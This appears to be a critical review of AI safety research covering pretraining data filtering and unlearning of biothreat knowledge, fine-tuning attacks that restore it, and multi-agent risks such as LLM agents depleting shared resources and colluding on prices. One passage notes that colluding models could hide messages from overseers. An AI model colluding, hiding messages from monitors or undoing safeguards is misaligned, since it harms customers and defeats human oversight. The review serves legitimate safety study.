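O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A weaker version used a small language model in the final stage to check the suspicious documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

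Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they didn't show the options together, but compared the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test, with no measurable loss of general ability.

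The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. When they fine-tuned the models on general text unrelated to biology, a model protected only by circuit breaking quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. This result answers an objection raised by Feng and colleagues, that a relearning test may itself supply the missing information. Because the general text taught the filtered models no hazardous biology, the circuit-broken model had almost certainly kept its knowledge.

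O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took less than a day on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than computing power, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. This cost is a real obstacle for an amateur but not for a government, and it disappears if somebody publishes a suitable dataset.

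Filtering also has drawbacks besides the computing time it takes. Someone has to decide what to remove before training begins, and correcting a mistake means training again. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead.

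### The dispute over the filtered models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of O'Brien and colleagues' models and reached a very different conclusion. Many different sets of weights give a model exactly the same answers but make it learn at different speeds. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the filtered model's weights to change its learning speed but not its answers, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps, with three repetitions.

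| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

They conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one accounts for the form of the weights. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Rewriting the filtered model's weights erased its disadvantage on the questions used for training, but it still scored 6 points below the unfiltered model on new questions. With only three runs, that gap could be due to chance. The main comparison also pairs a rewritten filtered model with an unfiltered one in its original form, whereas an attacker would choose the fastest form of either. Results after 293 steps are also weak evidence of what would happen after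 10,000.

Rosati and colleagues prove a stronger theoretical result, that the amount of harmful information in a released model cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery. In one of their examples, a model with a single weight, starting at 0, learns a label that is either +1 or −1 and then sees harmless examples whose correct answer is 0. With a step size of one half, the label moves the weight to +0.5 or −0.5, and each harmless example halves it. After ten harmless examples, the weight is about 0.0005 in size and the model's answer is practically 0, but the sign still reveals the label. If the label comes last instead, the weight holds exactly the same information, but relearning takes one step fewer. In another construction, a model with no information about the harmful task learns it in a single step. Developers therefore can't conclude that a model is safe just because it contains no harmful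 information, and have to test how quickly it learns.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a list of problems from August 2026, suggested that running tamper-resistance methods during pretraining might make them stronger. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text, and trained models of four sizes on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical research text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

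| Method | Smallest model, 113 million parameters (million tokens) | Largest model, 1.03 billion parameters (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

With suppression, recovering the knowledge from the largest model took about 20 times the resources it took with filtering alone, even though Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression more gently than in the smaller models. RMU hardly helped at any size. Suppression barely changed the largest model's ability to predict general text. Compared with filtering alone, it made the model somewhat worse at biology questions and did much more damage in medicine.

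Gradient ascent badly damages a model when developers apply it after training, so its success here is surprising. Ordinary training between the suppression steps may repair the general damage. O'Brien and colleagues had tried another active approach, adding false biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering.

The twentyfold improvement is large only in relative terms, since the largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens and 2.09 million is roughly 0.01% of that. The small figures for filtering don't directly contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different test from answering questions on biothreats, and a model may get better at predicting the text just by picking up its style. The results need repeating with much larger models and with knowledge that is actually dangerous.

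### Knowledge in the prompt and other gaps

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions on biological threats and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

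An agent with a search tool can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could find them too, so the model would add little. This seems right for a single, easily found fact, but less convincing for a long task in which the model has to find, select and combine material from many sources. Their test did not cover such tasks. Distillation has the same weakness, since it also leaves the model able to read and reason.

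This gap can be useful for a closed model. The developer could train the model without the hazardous material and give approved virologists access to a separate database of it. That would be a practical way to handle knowledge that only some people can use safely, and the developer wouldn't have to keep a second, more dangerous set of weights.

Filtering also works better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. These variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains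 of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Later experiments give some support to Li and colleagues' suggestion that developers unlearn again after customers have fine-tuned a model. Full fine-tuning undoes the unlearning produced by the method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), but the developer can then reapply the same weight change and recover most of the effect.

### What the law could mean by removal

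*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) addresses policymakers as well as researchers. Its contributors include people from law schools, companies and the Center for Democracy & Technology. O'Brien and colleagues cite it for the view that unlearning faces conceptual, technical and practical challenges. The experiments illustrate one conceptual problem, which is that a law requiring a company to remove a person's record could mean either that the weights must hold no trace of it or that the model must never reveal it.

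A company could meet either requirement and fail the other. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model gave nearly the same answers as one that had never seen Korean, but its weights still contained something that made Korean easy to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had learned little hazardous biology but could repeat it when given a passage containing it. Similarly, a model retrained without a patient's record could still reveal her illness if it found the record online.

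Suppressing answers is reasonable for many privacy complaints if the company keeps the weights secure, so that outsiders cannot fine-tune them, and tests for prompts that get around the suppression. It is inadequate if the company publishes the weights. Instead of requiring "unlearning", regulators would do better to specify whether they want answers suppressed or knowledge removed, and to ask for different evidence for each.

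### Use in released models

Developers have adopted filtering much more visibly than unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering for safety. According to O'Brien and colleagues, developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by 2025. None said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether the filtering resembled the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

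The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam's safety work as filtering and further training after pretraining, and does not list unlearning. Beam's developers removed sexually explicit material and sensitive personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms.

Developers of biological models have gone further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can restore some of the dual-use abilities, so here too filtering mainly makes misuse harder.

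### Progress on the seven problems

| Problem | Progress by 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Progress made | Che and colleagues' tampering tests expose knowledge that prompts miss, and O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that models could guess. A failed attack still doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. |
| Relearning | Partial progress | Filtering, distillation and suppression during training slow it down. Rosati and colleagues dispute the benefit of filtering, and no method prevents relearning altogether. |
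| Capabilities rebuilt from harmless knowledge | No direct test found for dangerous capabilities | Researchers have tested simple deductions from harmless facts, but not whether a model can assemble a long hazardous procedure. |
| Knowledge that is safe only in some hands | Partial progress | Filtered models can use material that the developer supplies, which would allow separate access for approved users. Nobody has shown that one set of weights can tell users apart reliably. |
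| Interventions on neurons and representations | Partial progress | Circuit breaking and sparse autoencoders can target a subject with few side effects, but much of the knowledge stays in the weights. |
| Repeated unlearning | Partial progress | Experiments confirmed that damage accumulates, and protecting earlier deletions from later updates reduces it. |
| Interactions with other safety measures | Partial progress on combining defences; no direct test found for hidden new routes | Filtering and circuit breaking cover some of each other's weaknesses. The claim that unlearning leads models to find new weapons pathways that are harder to detect remains a hypothesis. |

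## Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI: the three failure modes

Filtering and unlearning change what a single model can do, but they do little about harm that arises only when several models interact, even if each may be harmless alone. Hammond and colleagues study this kind of harm in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's researchers organised the work after discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Some case studies came from a hackathon the foundation held that year with Apart Research.

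"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" covers a risk only if it first appears, becomes much harder to deal with, or changes in kind when there are several agents. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one system, however serious it is. This excludes the problem of aligning an agent with its user, but not disputes between well-aligned agents.

Hammond and colleagues also wanted to describe both how harm comes about and what researchers should study. They point out that Clifton's agenda prioritizes research directions, while Dafoe and colleagues concentrated on the capabilities that cooperation requires. Their report has 13 case studies, drawn from past events, earlier research and three new experiments, which they ran only when they could find neither a suitable event nor a published result. Readers can check whether each case study shows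 the mechanism it is meant to illustrate, which makes the report easier to test than a list of questions.

### Two questions, three failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents share goals and whether people want them to cooperate. The table shows this classification for two agents.

| The agents' goals | People want cooperation | People don't want cooperation |
|---|---|---|
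| Identical | Miscoordination | Collusion |
| Partly shared | Conflict | Collusion |
| Completely opposed | Left out | Neither can gain by colluding |

The three failure modes leave out agents with completely opposed goals that people would like to see cooperate, because such agents cannot both gain from cooperating. Suppose two agents divide 10 points and care only about their own share. Moving from a split of 7 and 3 to one of 5 and 5 helps one agent exactly as much as it hurts the other. No change to the split benefits both, so there is no opportunity to cooperate that they could miss. For the same reason, they gain nothing by colluding unless there is a third party they can exploit.

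Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with what people want from the group.

### Miscoordination

Agents miscoordinate when they have identical preferences over outcomes but fall short of the best one. Two robots that one company sends to clear the same warehouse probably have identical preferences, and Hammond and colleagues think that a single principal using several agents is the most likely case in practice. Two runners who both want the gold medal don't have identical preferences, since each prefers a different winner.

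An agent that does well alone can still fail with a partner, because agents with shared goals often have many good but incompatible solutions. For example, driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a skilled driver who keeps left is dangerous where everyone else keeps right. In a two-player game of pure conflict, by contrast, an agent can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever its opponent does.

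The report's driving experiment tests a clash of this sort. An ambulance approaches two cars from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described each simulated scene in text, and two copies of GPT-3.5 then chose actions such as moving to the right lane or keeping their speed. The researchers had fine-tuned one copy on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. These copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies without this fine-tuning.

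A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few simulations. But the design almost guaranteed it, because two drivers who obey opposite rules will get in the way. The result mainly shows that the fine-tuned models stuck to their rules instead of adapting to each other. Fine-tuning might also have made the models worse drivers in general, so two models tuned on the same rule would have been a better comparison than untuned models. If they had cleared the road nearly every time, the clash of rules would have been the only plausible cause of the gap.

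The experiment also doesn't show how often such clashes will occur, because cars on the same road normally follow the same traffic law. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the test is simple and may not reflect real cars, which have complex sensors and continuous controls. The test illustrates miscoordination well but is very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Communication is the most obvious remedy. If one car signals that it is moving right, the other has no reason to distrust the signal, because both have the goal of letting the ambulance through. Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend concentrating on situations where agents can't exchange enough information, for example because they must act in a split second or protect private data. Agents then need conventions they already share, or the ability to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do.

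### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Examples include mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, wars, lawsuits and overfishing. A milder conflict arises if many AI assistants each book a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later, filling the restaurants with reservations that nobody will use.

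This definition covers waste but not exploitation. If one player defects against a cooperator and they get 5 and 0, no other outcome helps the cooperator without hurting the defector, so the outcome is on the frontier and doesn't count as conflict. The same may be true of a successful threat, where the victim gives in and the threat isn't carried out. Yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, even though their definition covers these only when they also turn out badly for whoever makes the threat.

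*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also raises concerns about military uses. It cites a 2024 experiment in which language models controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even though peaceful options were available.

### GovSim and the shared lake

The report's main evidence on everyday conflict is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. A run succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

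With a full lake, the agents can safely take 50 tons a month between them, or 10 each. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents can empty the lake. Each then has about 32 tons in total, compared with the 120 each would have had over the year by taking 10 a month.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on this game and two equivalent ones, about sheep on a common pasture and factories on a river, running each game five times per model. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 7 and GPT-4 in 1, while most models never succeeded and many exhausted the resource in the first month. Hammond and colleagues write that even the most advanced models depleted their resources in nearly half of all cases. That describes only GPT-4o, so their summary makes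 the 2024 results sound better than they were.

It is less clear that clashing interests caused the failures. Hammond and colleagues describe a cascade in which one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more. But Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Even a selfish agent should hold back if it wants fish next month. When the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the resource lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which also told the agents the level of harvesting above which the resource would shrink. The agents may therefore have benefited simply from having the calculation done for them, rather than from moral reasoning.

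### How newer models manage shared resources

Later studies changed the rules of GovSim, so their scores don't cleanly measure progress. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles each round, again up to its starting size. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, out of five runs per model. In the unequal games, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take no more than the others can, or a "king", who can take everything left.

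| Model | Equals (%) | With a boss (%) | With a king (%) | With a king who can lie about the pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o probably rose from 53% in GovSim to 100% among equals because the new game is easier. A better generation of models can't explain the rise, since GPT-4o was also the best model in the earlier test. In the new game, an agent earns 1 point for every $3 it takes, but each agent also receives a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. An agent that takes $3 therefore loses 0.75 points, for an immediate net gain of only 0.25. In GovSim, an agent keeps everything it catches and gets no immediate reward for what it leaves.

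The results are more worrying when one copy is king and can take everything, and they don't simply improve with newer models. GPT-5 managed the pool successfully in all five runs among equals but in none of the five with a king. With so few runs, small differences mean little, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, kept the lake and the five agents but made each agent need 7 tons a round to survive. Eight models played five runs each. When the agents had no power to make rules, the fish lasted 12 rounds and at least one agent survived in 29 of the 40 runs. GPT-5.4 Mini achieved this in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Mistral Large 3 also preserved the fish every time, but on average fewer than two of its five agents survived. The fish lasted without any agent starving in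 only 21 of the 40 runs.

Some recent models, then, reliably manage a simple shared resource among equals, so GovSim's best score of 53.3% no longer reflects what models can do. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Better reasoning may also help an agent see when it would gain from being selfish. The title of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) states that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where everyone benefits from contributions that each player would rather leave to others. This fits Tewolde and colleagues' finding that newer models nearly always defected in single-round dilemmas. A selfish model that understands how the lake's fish replenish has a reason to preserve them for later rounds, but a single-round game gives it no such reason to cooperate.

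### Incentives, trust and norms

An agent can give another a reason to cooperate by paying it to do so. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 but pays 2.5, leaving 2.5. A player who cooperates against a defector also ends up with 2.5, but would get only 1 by defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

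Hammond and colleagues call this peer incentivisation. A system designer can also set the payments from above, or an agent can try to influence how others learn without paying them. At the time of their report, researchers had tested these methods mainly on simple reinforcement-learning agents. Tewolde and colleagues later successfully used payment contracts between language models, but they enforced every contract. Outside the laboratory, the promise to pay 2.5 works only if the other player believes it. Establishing that trust requires practical ways for agents to make binding commitments and to show one another how they decide. Hammond and colleagues describe these as still largely theoretical.

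Norms can work without a reward for every act, but they have to hold when newcomers arrive. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into cooperation, then added a greedy agent. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

Formal rules may help more. Rehm let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the share of runs in which the fish lasted and nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. It also disappeared with a smaller lake, which could yield only 28 tons a round when the five agents needed 35. The agents often proposed expelling a member, then voted the proposal down. Adding a 100-ton reserve that they could share out by law raised the success rate in this setting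 from 2.5% to 27.5%.

Leadership can also help, depending on what the leader is allowed to do. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports the best welfare and survival when groups elected a leader's policy. According to Rehm, the leader guided the discussion but each agent still chose its own catch. Borah's king had no such limit, which suggests that designers should worry more about how much a leader can take than about whether a group has one.

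Hammond and colleagues point out a practical difficulty with all these remedies. Companies with competing interests will build their agents separately, so a method is unlikely to help if it requires every agent to use the same learning algorithm or requires someone to change the agents' goals.

### Collusion in the petrol market

Markets need sellers to compete, so cooperation between their pricing agents can hurt customers. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. The word usually has a narrower meaning, which is secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, often against the law. It may be hard to say that a pricing program intends to collude, and existing law may not apply to programs that never exchanged a message.

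The main example of collusion in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" is the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The paper reports that adoption raised margins (a station's price minus the wholesale price) by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. It says the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted to collude.

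The 28% figure comes from a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues. They found a 28% rise in margins where both stations adopted the software, but no change where only one did. Hammond and colleagues leave out this condition. The abstract of the published version (2024) omits the figure but reports that margins rose only if all stations adopted, in markets with two stations and in those with three. This supports the finding but not the exact percentage, which is best treated as a working-paper estimate.

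A percentage rise in margins adds much less money than the same percentage rise in prices. If a litre sells for €1.40 and the station's margin is 8 cents, a 28% increase in the margin adds about 2.2 cents, or 1.6% of the price.

The condition strengthens the case for softened competition. If the software merely predicted demand better, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. The evidence is still indirect, because Assad and colleagues had no record of who used the software and inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing. Stations that adopt may also differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since the decision at headquarters should depend less on conditions at any one station.

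None of this shows what the programs were doing. They might have learned to punish price cuts, or matched them so fast that a cut no longer attracted customers. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, said in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption "may have softened competition". This is a fairer summary than Hammond and colleagues' claim that the algorithms adapted to collude.

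### Pricing by language models

Experiments with language models let researchers study more closely how high prices arise. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the pricing algorithms in earlier studies often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. Language models need no such training and can follow ordinary written instructions, so a shop could start using one at once.

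Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on large language models in simulated markets with a few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Analysis of their behaviour showed that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices, which is closer to deliberate restraint than to missing chances to undercut one another. Small and apparently harmless changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed prices. A company could therefore cause collusion by accident, and a regulator who read its instructions might see nothing wrong.

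Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) placed agents in a market with several products, where firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as the total rises. The agents cooperated and split the market.

A simple case shows why this is profitable. Suppose two firms can each sell two products at no cost, and the price of each product is 12 minus the total quantity sold. If they compete in both, each firm sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If each takes one product for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, while customers pay 50% more per unit. Either firm could then earn an extra 9 by selling 3 units of the other's product at a price of 3. Dividing the market therefore depends on both firms resisting a short-term gain, just as preserving the lake does. The abilities that researchers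 want agents to show in GovSim could make them better at colluding in a market.

As well as harming customers, collusion between AI systems could undermine several safety proposals that have one system check or criticise another. Overseers may not detect it by reading the systems' conversations, because language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text.

Hammond and colleagues found few proposals for preventing collusion, nearly all limited to simple markets. They contradict themselves on one that involves adjusting the tick size, the smallest step by which a price can change. They cite a 2022 study in their section on collusion as showing that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion, but in their section on governance they cite the same study for the suggestion that regulators reduce the tick size.

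## Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI: the seven risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that makes miscoordination, conflict or collusion more likely, largely regardless of the agents' goals. Private information is one example. Two robots with the same goal may get in each other's way because each knows something the other doesn't, and two companies' bargaining agents may fail to reach a deal for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors and expect several to contribute to a single failure. For instance, private information might start a conflict, the agents' reactions to each other might escalate it, and a lack of trust might prevent a settlement.

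The risk factors also cover agents that cause harm through incompetence or because someone attacks them. The three failure modes depend on the agents' objectives, so they don't describe such cases well.

| Risk factor | How it makes failure more likely | Main example in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another does not | Trading agents that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
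| Network effects | Errors and other changes spread through the connections between agents | News articles that a model rewrote eight times |
| Selection pressures | Training, customers or markets favour agents with harmful traits | Cooperation over ten generations of agents |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another's reactions | The 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they make dangerous ones | Automated nuclear retaliation |
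| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that its members lack | None |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction gives attackers new methods and targets, the subject of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper | Attacks that divide a task between models |

### Network effects

The main evidence on network effects is Hammond and colleagues' own experiment. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humor. After each rewrite, a new copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

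If each rewrite keeps the same fraction r of the accuracy, then 0.96 × r⁸ = 0.60, so r is about 0.94. An editor who checked a single rewrite might well accept a 6% loss, but at that rate accuracy would fall to about 30% after 20 rewrites. The real rate may not be constant, because the most easily lost details probably disappear first.

Hammond and colleagues present this as evidence that AI networks can spread falsehoods and bias, which goes beyond what they measured. A version for teenagers loses a mark whether it omits the date of a court ruling or gets it wrong, so a lost mark doesn't always indicate a falsehood. The questions didn't test for bias. For that, the report relies on a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023).

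The experiment also probably didn't need a network. A single model rewriting its own work eight times would presumably do just as badly, and the report is meant to exclude risks that arise in essentially the same way with one system. In a real network, one article may be the source for many others, which spreads its mistakes further, but readers can also compare versions and notice disagreements. An attack by Gu and colleagues (2024), which the report also describes, depends much more clearly on connections between agents. One manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent per round, it would reach a million agents in 20 rounds.

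Newer models probably lose less. The best recent evidence is *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), which tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. The edits came in pairs, with the second undoing the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. After eight edits, GPT-4o had preserved 19.9% of the content, GPT 5.4 82.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.9%. Gemini's result is equivalent to preserving about 98.5% per edit.

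That 98.5% isn't directly comparable with the 94% in the news experiment, because Laban and colleagues wanted everything back unchanged, whereas a humorous rewrite is supposed to change the text. But the gap between older and newer models on the same task is large enough to suggest real progress. The losses still add up, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was down to 80.9% after 20 edits. The errors were sparse but severe, so a person who spot-checks a document could easily miss them.

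How much a text is distorted depends on the instructions as well as the model. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that longer chains often distort a text more, but that restrictive prompts and a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, reduce the damage. A publisher could therefore avoid part of the loss by asking for a faithful rewrite. An error that is already circulating would be harder to remove. According to *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a false claim can stay in a community's supply of information even when the articles that repeat it don't endorse it.

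### Selection pressures

Developers and customers keep the agents that perform well and drop the others, so traits that help an agent survive become more common. Hammond and colleagues worry that competition will favour deception or aggression, especially if an agent succeeds by beating others rather than by doing its job well.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied how cooperation changes under selection. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, half of them are donors who decide how much to give to a partner, and the partner receives twice that amount. The same two agents never meet again, so the partner can't return the favor. But each donor sees how much its partner gave last time, so a generous agent can still gain if later donors reward it. After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survive, and six new agents write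 their strategies after reading those of the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models, with ten generations per run.

Only the agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-4o agents grew less generous. In the strategies that Vallinder and Hughes give as typical, GPT-4o's opening gift fell from 20% of its holdings in the first generation to 6% in the tenth, while Claude's rose from 40% to 62%.

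Even Claude failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs. In the failed runs, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group has to start above some threshold to avoid ending up in mutual defection. This is plausible, but five runs are too few to establish it.

Their measure of cooperation, the average amount that agents hold at the end, also magnifies small differences in generosity. If every donor gave away half its holdings each time, the average would be about 394 units. At 60% it would be about 931, and at 100% it would reach the maximum of 30,720. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as another without being twice as generous.

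The 2025 report summarises this experiment badly. It gives cooperation rates of around 80–90% for Claude, about 70% and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60% for Gemini. But Vallinder and Hughes compared final resources, and Gemini ended with more than GPT-4o. The report also describes Claude's cooperation as consistently high, even though two of its five runs failed. This is surprising, since Hughes is an author of both papers. All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is no guide to the same companies' current models.

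Selection may not have caused the changes at all. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have drifted in those directions whenever they rewrote a strategy, regardless of which agents survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they didn't rule this out.

Later studies have extended the work but not repeated it exactly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies the subject with newer models from several companies, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) adds public gossip to a similar game. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), includes the missing control, but in a different experiment. In it, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds.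 Each agent began with 1,000 units and earned 100 per answer. New agents, whose instructions were altered copies of a successful agent's, replaced those that went bankrupt.

One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, so they had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another had no fine for wrong answers but charged 1 unit per output token. A neutral version removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

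| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round (%) | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37 → 94 | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37 → 10 | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38 → 67 | 310 → 383 |

Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming to cut corners. Charging for tokens favoured agents that wrote less, and those agents were worse at arithmetic. The change in the neutral version wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that repeated rewriting may account for up to half of the improvement in the first market. In the second market, accuracy fell far below the neutral level, which is strong evidence of selection. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't study cooperation, so they leave open whether selection explains what happened in the donor game. But they do show that a market can produce a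 harmful trait that no one rewarded, which is the 2025 report's main warning.

### Destabilising dynamics

A feedback loop occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other charges 20% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 76 rounds. Each rule is reasonable if the other seller's price stays fixed.

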